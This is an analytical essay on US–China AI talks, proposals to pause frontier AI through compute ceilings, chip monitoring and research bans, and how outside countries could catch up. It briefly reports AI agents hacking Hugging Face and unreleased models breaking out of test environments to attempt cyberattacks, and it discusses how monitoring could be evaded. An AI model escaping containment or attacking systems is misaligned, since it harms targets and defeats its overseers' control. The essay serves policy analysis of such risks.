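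President Xi visited Washington later that week. Both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both statements. Their wording is almost identical, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence," the name Trump prefers.

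Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Bessent said he wanted protocols for the main risks, including AI agents escaping control and non-state actors launching attacks, according to the Hong Kong news report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (信報財經新聞).

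He was asked about a recent case in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have thought the US government was attacking, and a quick message from Washington could have prevented a dangerous response. But a channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

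The governments planned another exchange for November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. On November 24, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. The exchange may have taken place only as part of the summit, or not at all.

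Bessent said after the summit that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called this one of the trip's main achievements. But he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would let an army leave many smaller decisions to a machine, such as which vehicle a drone attacks.

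China's official accounts do not settle the question. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military use. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese adds only that Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. Official summaries are selective, so Bessent may well be right that the presidents agreed, but without a published text nobody outside the two governments can tell what they promised.

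None of these steps slows AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

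### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay asked developers to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could catch up. Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast." He was worried about cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and losing control of AI systems.

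Amodei had long argued that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. He now thought this was not enough, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. Other companies' leaders were also under pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a voluntary slowdown, and that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the leader of Elon Musk's xAI also called for a slower pace.

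These executives had an interest in the outcome, since a slowdown that everyone observed could protect the leading companies. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers and seeking rules that favor it. But a slowdown would also delay the products these companies are racing to sell, so self-interest does not fully explain the proposal.

The US government did not take it up. Bessent said that AI companies were responsible for what their agents did and could slow down whenever they liked. He did not address the executives' problem, which was that a company loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

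Beijing was more sympathetic to the concern but did not endorse the proposed slowdown. Xi said in Washington, and again in Shenzhen, that AI must stay under human control. Neither the September announcement nor China's accounts of the November meeting included a slower pace. China had reason to be wary, since the leading American companies proposed the slowdown while they were ahead.

If only American companies slowed down, China would be the state outside the limits. Amodei warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore wanted both countries to stop.

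### The strictest proposal

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI could cause human extinction. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their November 2025 proposal includes a complete draft agreement.

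Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would take the lead and be the first members of a governing Executive Council. The council could admit other powerful states, but keeping it small would make the rules easier to change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The agreement would have to expand beyond the two rivals, and they would try to bring in nearly every other state.

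The main restriction is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train another on that scale. The researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

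To enforce this rule, governments would need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to these chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this requirement would affect many universities and small companies, but not people with ordinary computers.

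A cluster of 16 chips would be just small enough to escape monitoring. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the cluster would pass the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. A single small cluster is therefore a poor way to cheat. But a hundred of them, costing about $50 million in total, could reach the upper limit in about a week if they could exchange data fast enough. Inspectors would have to look for groups of small clusters working together as well as for large data centers.

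### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on training compute would weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the start could be matched three years later with 10²⁴ FLOP.

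The chip rule would weaken at the same rate. If inspectors began by monitoring clusters of more than 16 chips, then to prevent the same training they would have to monitor clusters of more than about five chips after one year, more than about two after two years, and single chips after three. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

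The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. It would allow narrower uses such as self-driving cars. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. To detect secret research, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be a sign of such research.

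The draft's restriction on research is its hardest part to verify, and would be the hardest to accept in a country that values scientific freedom. INF inspectors could check for missiles leaving a factory, but a researcher can develop a better training method without building anything an inspector would notice. Scher and colleagues dislike the restriction, but their argument for it is strong, because limiting compute alone would only postpone the result they want to prevent.

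They acknowledge that the agreement would also prevent many benefits of better AI, end the American lead, hurt technology companies and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept that a government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

A party could also break out of the agreement quickly, because the agreement would not destroy the chips. Under the INF Treaty the parties destroyed their missiles, so rebuilding the force would have taken years. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, and estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they preferred to let people keep using existing AI.

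The draft may also have come too late to work as intended. Its authors warned that governments needed to stop training before it produced a model that was dangerous to use, because a limit on training would not control a model that already existed. Goldstein and Salib report that by the fall of 2026 several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. These models are far from superintelligence, but an agreement reached now would probably have to control how companies run their strongest models as well as how they train new ones.

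### What terms would China accept?

Scher and colleagues expect governments to agree once they understand the danger. They conceded that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025, and nothing the two governments have signed since suggests that this has changed. Goldstein and Salib start instead from the rivalry between the two countries. In an October 2026 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, they argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and offer not to do so if both countries slow down.

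The objection they expect from China is strong, because different ways of slowing down affect the country that is behind very differently. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, as Scher and colleagues assumed, and two years ahead of the nearest outsider. Suppose also that all three would advance at the same speed without a slowdown, and that the outsider keeps that speed whatever the other two do.

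| Bargain | How far China stays behind the United States | When the outsider catches the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | Never |
| Both move at half speed | 12 months | After 4 years |
| Both stop where they are | Permanently | After 2 years |
| Both stop at the current US level | Level after 6 months | After 2 years |

If both countries moved at half speed, China's delay would double, because China would need a year to cover ground that used to take six months. If both stopped, China could never catch up while the bargain lasted. Only a shared ceiling would give China equality, much as Fu Cong demanded for nuclear weapons in 2020. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest because it sets the same compute limit for everyone. But it would let both countries keep their existing models, so an American lead in those could last.

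A threat might make the first two bargains more acceptable by making the alternative worse. NATO's 1979 offer to negotiate while preparing to deploy missiles worked this way, although Moscow gave up its missiles only after American ones had arrived.

Chips are the obvious means of American pressure. Bessent said in November that the most advanced American AI chip China could buy was the H200, which he called Nvidia's second tier, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, the United States could slow China down for some time by withholding chips. But he also said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, so the threat may become less effective.

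The United States also has to be willing to ease the pressure in return. So far it has kept chip controls separate from the AI talks, and it tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit without publicly offering to relax them in exchange for a mutual slowdown. China could reasonably conclude that it will face these controls whether or not it agrees to slow down, which would give it little reason to agree. Washington would have to make the controls negotiable, which would anger Americans who see them as a way to stay ahead.

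### Which bargains could an outsider undermine?

Several bargains are possible between an incident channel and a halt. One would be a set of common rules for developers. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would go further than Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, because a company could not release a model that had not met them.

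| Bargain | What the parties give up | What an outsider could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | Very little |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Very little |
| Human control of military AI | Some speed in battle | Pressure a party that might have to fight it |
| Common rules for release | Time and money before each release | Win customers with untested models |
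| Slower development | Part of their lead over others | Catch up gradually |
| Halt | Further progress in general AI | Catch up sooner, and build what the parties sought to prevent |

An incident channel would stay useful however strong outsiders became. It could even become more useful, because either government might mistake an attack by a third country's AI for the other's work, and the channel would let the other say it was not responsible. Sharing testing methods would also stay useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability helps the government that runs it even if a company elsewhere never uses it.

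Rules for releasing models would be more vulnerable to competition from other countries. If testing delayed each American and Chinese model by two months, a company in a third country that skipped the tests could offer customers a newer model. The two governments could reduce this problem by applying the rules to every model sold in their own markets, since few companies would want to lose access to them. They would have much less influence over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

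An outsider would take longer to undermine a slowdown than a halt. In the example, it needs four years to catch an American industry moving at half speed, but only two if that industry has stopped. The actual times could be shorter, because researchers and investors might move to the country without limits, or longer, because outsiders learn from leading models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Scher and colleagues expected that, without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would undermine a US–China halt in "a couple of years."

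An outsider could also undermine a halt more completely than it could the INF Treaty. China's missiles did not bring back the Soviet missiles that the treaty had removed from Europe, so the parties kept much of what they had bargained for. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, one developer anywhere could cause the disaster that the halt was meant to prevent. The parties would then have gained only time, although a few more years of safety research could still be very valuable.

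The outsider might also give the parties a reason to leave, depending on whether they think they could control superintelligence. A government that expects any superintelligence to escape human control gains nothing by building it first, so it would have reason to stay in the agreement and try to stop the outsider. But a government that thinks it could control superintelligence would fear that a rival might build it first, and would want to resume development. Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that Washington is much closer to the second view.

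The lighter bargains might lead to stricter ones. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and the incident channel could be such a start. It would at least give officials practice in reporting failures to each other, which any stricter agreement would require. But the P5 process has produced no limit on nuclear weapons in more than 15 years, so a dialogue on AI could also continue for years while development goes on at full speed.

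## Who could reach the AI frontier from outside, and how soon?

No country except the United States and China is close to building a frontier model on its own. Several others have some of the money, chips, electricity and researchers they would need, and a US–China halt would give them time to acquire the rest. On plausible assumptions, an outsider that kept buying chips would need roughly two to four years, while one that could get no new chips might need more than ten.

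### Which countries have the means?

Most of the world's AI chips go to the United States and China, the two likely parties to a bargain. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data. Training is even more concentrated, with the two countries holding nearly all the estimated training compute behind frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg updated in August.

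Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives figures for other regions. It measures data centers by their power draw in gigawatts (GW) and puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

| Place | AI data centers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All of Europe, including Britain | 2 GW | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
| France | almost 8 GW | Forecast for 2031 |
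| United Kingdom | at least one site above 0.5 GW | Forecast for 2031 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Announced |
| India | 5 GW | Announced |
| South Korea | 4 GW | Announced |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | Announced |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | Announced |
| Japan | sites of several hundred megawatts | Planned |

Some of these announced sites will open late or never. Even the 2 GW that Europe should have by the end of this year is a small base for a frontier program. A year earlier, OpenAI alone was using about 1.9 GW, with computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Europe's capacity also belongs to many owners, most of whom have other uses for it.

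The UAE, South Korea and France look like the strongest candidates because they have AI developers as well as plans for data centers. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk, names these three as the notable sources of models outside the United States and China. The UAE has the largest single project, but Epoch AI warned in April that the war in Iran could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. South Korea produces much of the specialized memory that AI chips need, which would help it bargain for the chips. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models.

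Britain and Canada have excellent researchers but fewer independent companies. Britain's most important AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. India has many engineers and large plans but no model near the frontier, and Japan's planned sites are smaller. Israel has skilled chip designers and AI researchers, but Europe 2031 does not list it among the countries planning gigawatt-scale sites.

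Russia isn't on that list either. It may have the strongest motive of any candidate to ignore a bargain between Washington and Beijing, but it is among the least able to reach the frontier, because American export controls have barred it from legally buying advanced AI chips since 2022.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. A group of them might get closer by pooling chips and staff, though they would have to agree on who controlled the result.

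Some candidates might prefer to join a halt. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed a slower pace in September and that eight EU members backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. But supporting limits is easy for countries that are far behind, and their governments might change their minds if a halt gave them a chance to lead.

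### Which firms could escape the parties' laws?

A treaty binds states, which must then bind their companies through domestic law. American law would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese law would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Neither would cover Mistral in Paris or Cohere in Toronto, except in their dealings with American or Chinese customers and suppliers.

Many companies have their headquarters in one country and their operations in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection proves that the government has control.

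In a halt, the US government and the host government might both have a say over the same laboratory or data center. The United States could order Google to stop certain research, and Google would have to pass the order on to its London laboratory, but American inspectors could not enter the building without British consent. Similarly, Washington can give orders to the American company that owns a data center in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE controls the site's land and electricity.

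A company that wanted to escape a halt might move its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, but it would also need chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that moved abroad would therefore probably still rent chips from an American company, which the US government could order to stop supplying it.

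This protection has gaps, because other owners hold the remaining 29%. Epoch AI found in May that top developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a new customer might find a seller. A whole company would struggle to move its staff, customers and contracts without its government noticing, but a few dozen researchers who resigned and started again in another country would be much harder to stop.

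### How does capability spread?

An outsider can buy the means to build a strong model or obtain one that somebody else has built. Buying chips is the most visible method. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, doubling about every nine months. If an outsider kept a constant share of those sales, its purchases would grow just as fast.

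Data centers to house the chips can be built quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site should take 12 months.

Making the chips is far harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that is all China can do after years of effort, the UAE or Canada will not soon supply itself. Smuggling is a more realistic way around a ban. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It says this range is somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates but overlaps with them.

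Better algorithms let an outsider do more with the chips it has. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year, but an outsider benefits fully only if researchers publish their methods or it can rediscover them. American and Chinese laboratories do much of this research, so a halt that also stopped their work on algorithms would slow progress for everyone else, though it is unknown by how much.

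#### Open-weight models

An outsider can also download an open-weight model. Researchers measure how far these models trail closed ones by checking when a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that score. The best closed model had reached 60 by then.

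Other measurements come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Test | Lag behind closed models, in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, June 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
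| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

The lag is longer on private questions, probably because developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen. They also choose which results to advertise. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot AI published scores on 35 benchmarks when it announced the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Government testers are more skeptical. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

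The lag between open models and the best closed ones may not be shrinking overall. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills has fallen from the six to ten months it found for earlier models, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Judging by all these measurements, anyone with enough hardware can probably run a model four to ten months behind the best closed ones.

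These lags are for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are both Chinese, so they don't show how fast a country outside a US–China bargain could develop AI. If China joined a halt, its companies would stop producing better models for others to download, which would slow countries outside the bargain too. Those countries would keep the models already published, so they would start only months behind, but they would have to make any further progress themselves.

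#### Copying, theft and staff

A developer can also send a stronger model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. This costs much less than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. García Herrero notes that Amodei's call for a slower pace included a crackdown on distillation.

During a halt, an outsider could keep distilling any closed model it could reach over the internet. It could approach that model's level but would struggle to go far beyond it, because the model would no longer be improving. There is no good measurement of how much time distillation saves, partly because a company that does it without permission has reason to hide it.

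Theft could remove the lag entirely, because a model's parameters are just a large file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive, as would a closed model of the same size. The thief would still need powerful hardware to run the model and far more to improve it.

Researchers know things that no file or published paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Few people can do frontier research, so a few hundred moving to a small country could matter a great deal to it. Switzerland and Singapore already have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A ban on research would give many specialists in the United States and China a reason to look for work abroad.

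### Where the six-month and two-year estimates come from

Scher and colleagues cite one source, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, for both their estimates: six months for a US pause alone and a couple of years for a US–China halt without global enforcement. *AI Trends* is a web page from a company that tests AI models, and it charts the best model from each country over time. The chart shows how far behind each country has been, but it does not forecast how long a country would take to catch a leader that had stopped.

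The six-month figure is a fairly reliable measure of China's lag. Finke, citing newer data from Epoch AI, puts the lag at around seven months. It is less certain that China would need the same time to cover the remaining distance alone, but it has the companies, chips and staff to try.

The two-year figure is much weaker. Scher and colleagues give no calculation for it. A country two years behind might need less than two years, because it could build on published models and methods, or more, because it has never trained a model on that scale and may lack the chips. Artificial Analysis has also revised its index several times since 2025. According to Globaia, a visualization group, the latest version re-scored only the newest models, and Globaia switched its own chart to another index for that reason.

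Catching up also would not give the outsider superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get there from the current frontier. An outsider that caught up after two years would still have to make discoveries that no one else had made, perhaps with far fewer chips than the American companies have now.

### An illustrative calculation

To see what the time to catch up depends on, suppose a non-party has 1/100 of the "effective compute" it needs to match the best existing model. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer can perform, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In chips alone, a hundredfold gap would be like having 17,000 H100s when OpenAI has 1.7 million. These starting figures are hypothetical.

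If the non-party's chips double each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year. It starts with a hundredth of what it needs, so after n years it has 6ⁿ/100 of that amount. It reaches the full amount when 6ⁿ = 100, which gives n = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

| Chips each year | Algorithms each year | Growth in effective compute | Years to arrive |
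|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 3 times as efficient | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Double | 1.5 times as efficient | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| No new chips | 3 times as efficient | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| No new chips | 1.5 times as efficient | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |

Cutting off an outsider's chips delays it by only 1.6 years if algorithms keep improving threefold. Slowing algorithmic progress by half causes the same delay. Doing both adds almost nine years, because the outsider then has no way to catch up quickly. An outsider that started with a tenth of what it needed would take half as long in every row, so the strongest outsiders could reach the frontier in little more than a year.

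The calculation leaves out several things. The outsider might start from a published model and need less compute. But it might also waste a year on failed training runs or lack engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together. The rates would probably change too, since progress in algorithms may depend on running experiments on many chips. If so, an outsider without new chips probably couldn't keep up a threefold rate.

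The times apply only if the frontier stays still, as it would in a halt, because in a race the leaders advance it every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

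If everyone shares the same algorithms, an outsider that doubles its chips while the leaders quadruple theirs falls from 1/100 of their level to 1/200 in a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A country that set out in 2023 to match it would have needed about 17 times as many chips by the end of 2025 as it had planned for, but 103,000 would still have been enough if OpenAI had stopped adding chips in 2023.

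A slowdown falls between the two. If the leaders' effective compute still triples every year while the outsider's grows sixfold, the gap halves each year and the outsider catches up after 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

### How many outsiders could exceed the ceiling?

An outsider could break a compute ceiling long before reaching the frontier. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. (The earlier calculation for clusters of 16 assumed a higher speed.) At 40%, one chip performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so roughly 1,000 chips could reach the ceiling in a month.

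1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that, and so could almost any government. Britain's public Isambard-AI supercomputer, with more than 5,000 comparable chips, could reach the ceiling in less than a week. 1,000 H100s would draw a little over one megawatt, by OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity. Europe 2031's list of European AI data centers starts at 10 megawatts, so even the smallest site on it could probably exceed the ceiling in a few days.

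Dozens of non-parties could therefore simultaneously do what the two parties had forbidden their own companies to do. The parties might respond to one such project with pressure or sanctions, but finding fifty would be much harder, and the parties' own companies would complain about each one.

Most of these projects would not be dangerous at first, because a model at the ceiling would be well behind the best existing ones. The danger would grow as algorithms improved.

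If the parties chose a higher ceiling, fewer outsiders could exceed it. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 100,000 H100s running for a month, and the chips would cost roughly $3 billion to buy. Far fewer non-parties could manage that, and their data centers would be easier to see. Finke assumes a limit of this general kind, about as much as one American data center contributes to a frontier training run today. But a higher ceiling would also let the parties train stronger models themselves, so it would give them less protection against their own companies.

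### Does it matter who gets there?

With missiles, ownership mattered a great deal because each party worried about the weapons that might one day hit it. In the INF talks, Moscow wanted to count British and French missiles, but Washington had no reason to fear them.

The same is true of AI if the main danger is that a rival will use it to gain military or economic power. Washington would then worry about Russia and largely ignore Canada. Beijing would worry about Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states that host American companies, and might think the United States could continue development through them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have limited time to pull ahead. On that view, a large data center in an allied country is an asset to the United States.

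If the danger is instead that people will lose control of an AI system, Washington would have to worry about a system built by an ally such as Canada as much as one of the same ability built by an enemy such as Russia. Washington can trust Britain not to fire a missile at it because the British government decides whether to fire. But that government's friendly intentions would not protect anyone from an AI system that escaped a British laboratory's control.

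The risk of an accident may still differ between an ally and a hostile government. An ally might test its systems more carefully, admit American inspectors or stop when asked, as West Germany did when it gave up its Pershing missiles. A hostile government might hide a failure until it was too late for anyone to help. But the lower risk comes from being careful, and some allies might be less careful than some rivals.

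A closed model in an allied country poses a modest risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists if its owner guards it well. Once a company there publishes a model or has it stolen, the company's being in a friendly country does not protect people from an attack that uses it.

If Washington and Beijing both feared losing control of AI, they would worry about the same outsiders, which was never true with missiles. But there would be many more outsiders to worry about, and the United States would have to restrain its own allies and partners, which make up most of the countries, apart from China, with the best prospects of reaching the frontier.

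## What could keep outsiders from undoing an AI bargain?

To get other countries to respect limits on AI, the United States and China could withhold chips, reward countries that joined, penalize those that stayed out, or offer them all a say in the rules. If an outsider approached the frontier anyway, the two governments could loosen their own limits or, as Scher and colleagues propose, use force. Similar methods have partly limited the spread of nuclear weapons and have worked very well against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the world might not survive even one failure with superintelligence, whereas it could survive a few in those cases.

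### Who controls the supply of chips?

Supply denial means that the parties work together to keep non-parties from getting the means to build what the treaty limits. It is the most promising remedy because so few companies can make AI chips. The table follows Scher and colleagues' 2025 description.

| Step | Dominant companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
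| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most AI chips. A country trying to copy this supply chain in secret would have to master every step.

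But the United States and China do not control all of these steps. They would need the Dutch and South Korean governments to cooperate, and South Korea is one of the outsiders most likely to reach the frontier. They would be asking South Korea to help enforce a ban against itself, so they would probably need it as a member from the start.

Taiwan is a harder case because China claims it as Chinese territory and would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has said it will follow the treaty's principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

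Under the draft, parties could normally buy AI chips, but non-parties could not. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A non-party could still rent chips inside a party's territory, where inspectors could check how it used them, although the parties could also cut off this access.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They add that export controls make this easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to cooperate.

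China's own chip industry is the obvious gap in any effort to keep AI chips from outsiders. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, but it could supply a small outsider. A bargain would turn China from the main target of American chip controls into a partner in enforcing them, and Washington would have to offer something in return. Under the draft, China could normally buy American AI chips. Both governments would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even between parties. Neither would like this rule, because the United States could keep the best machines out of China and China could block their delivery to a new factory in Arizona.

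Chips that outsiders already own are another gap. The earlier catch-up times of 4.2 and 11.4 years for an outsider without new chips were based on the assumption that its old ones lasted forever. If it lost a fifth of them each year, catching up would take 5.3 years if algorithms improved quickly or 25 if they improved slowly. An outsider would probably try to keep its old chips running, so the real losses might be smaller. Either way, supply denial would work best together with the limits on research that Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose.

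### Would rivals withhold chips from their friends?

The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar with nuclear technology during the Cold War. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year the two superpowers and five other exporters began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear sales, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

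The United States and the Soviet Union also shared intelligence. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test. South Africa called it off, but later built six bombs in secret and then gave them up.

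Each superpower also restrained its own allies. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon nuclear weapons work in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union took back used reactor fuel from Eastern Europe so that its allies could not extract plutonium from it. In 2015, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this cooperation as collusion. Each superpower had reason to hold back its allies if the other did the same, and both kept their lead over everyone else.

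The collusion slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Pakistan got centrifuge designs from a European company. Exporters also often made exceptions when a friend was useful against a rival. China helped Pakistan with its bomb because it saw Pakistan as a counterweight to India. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India.

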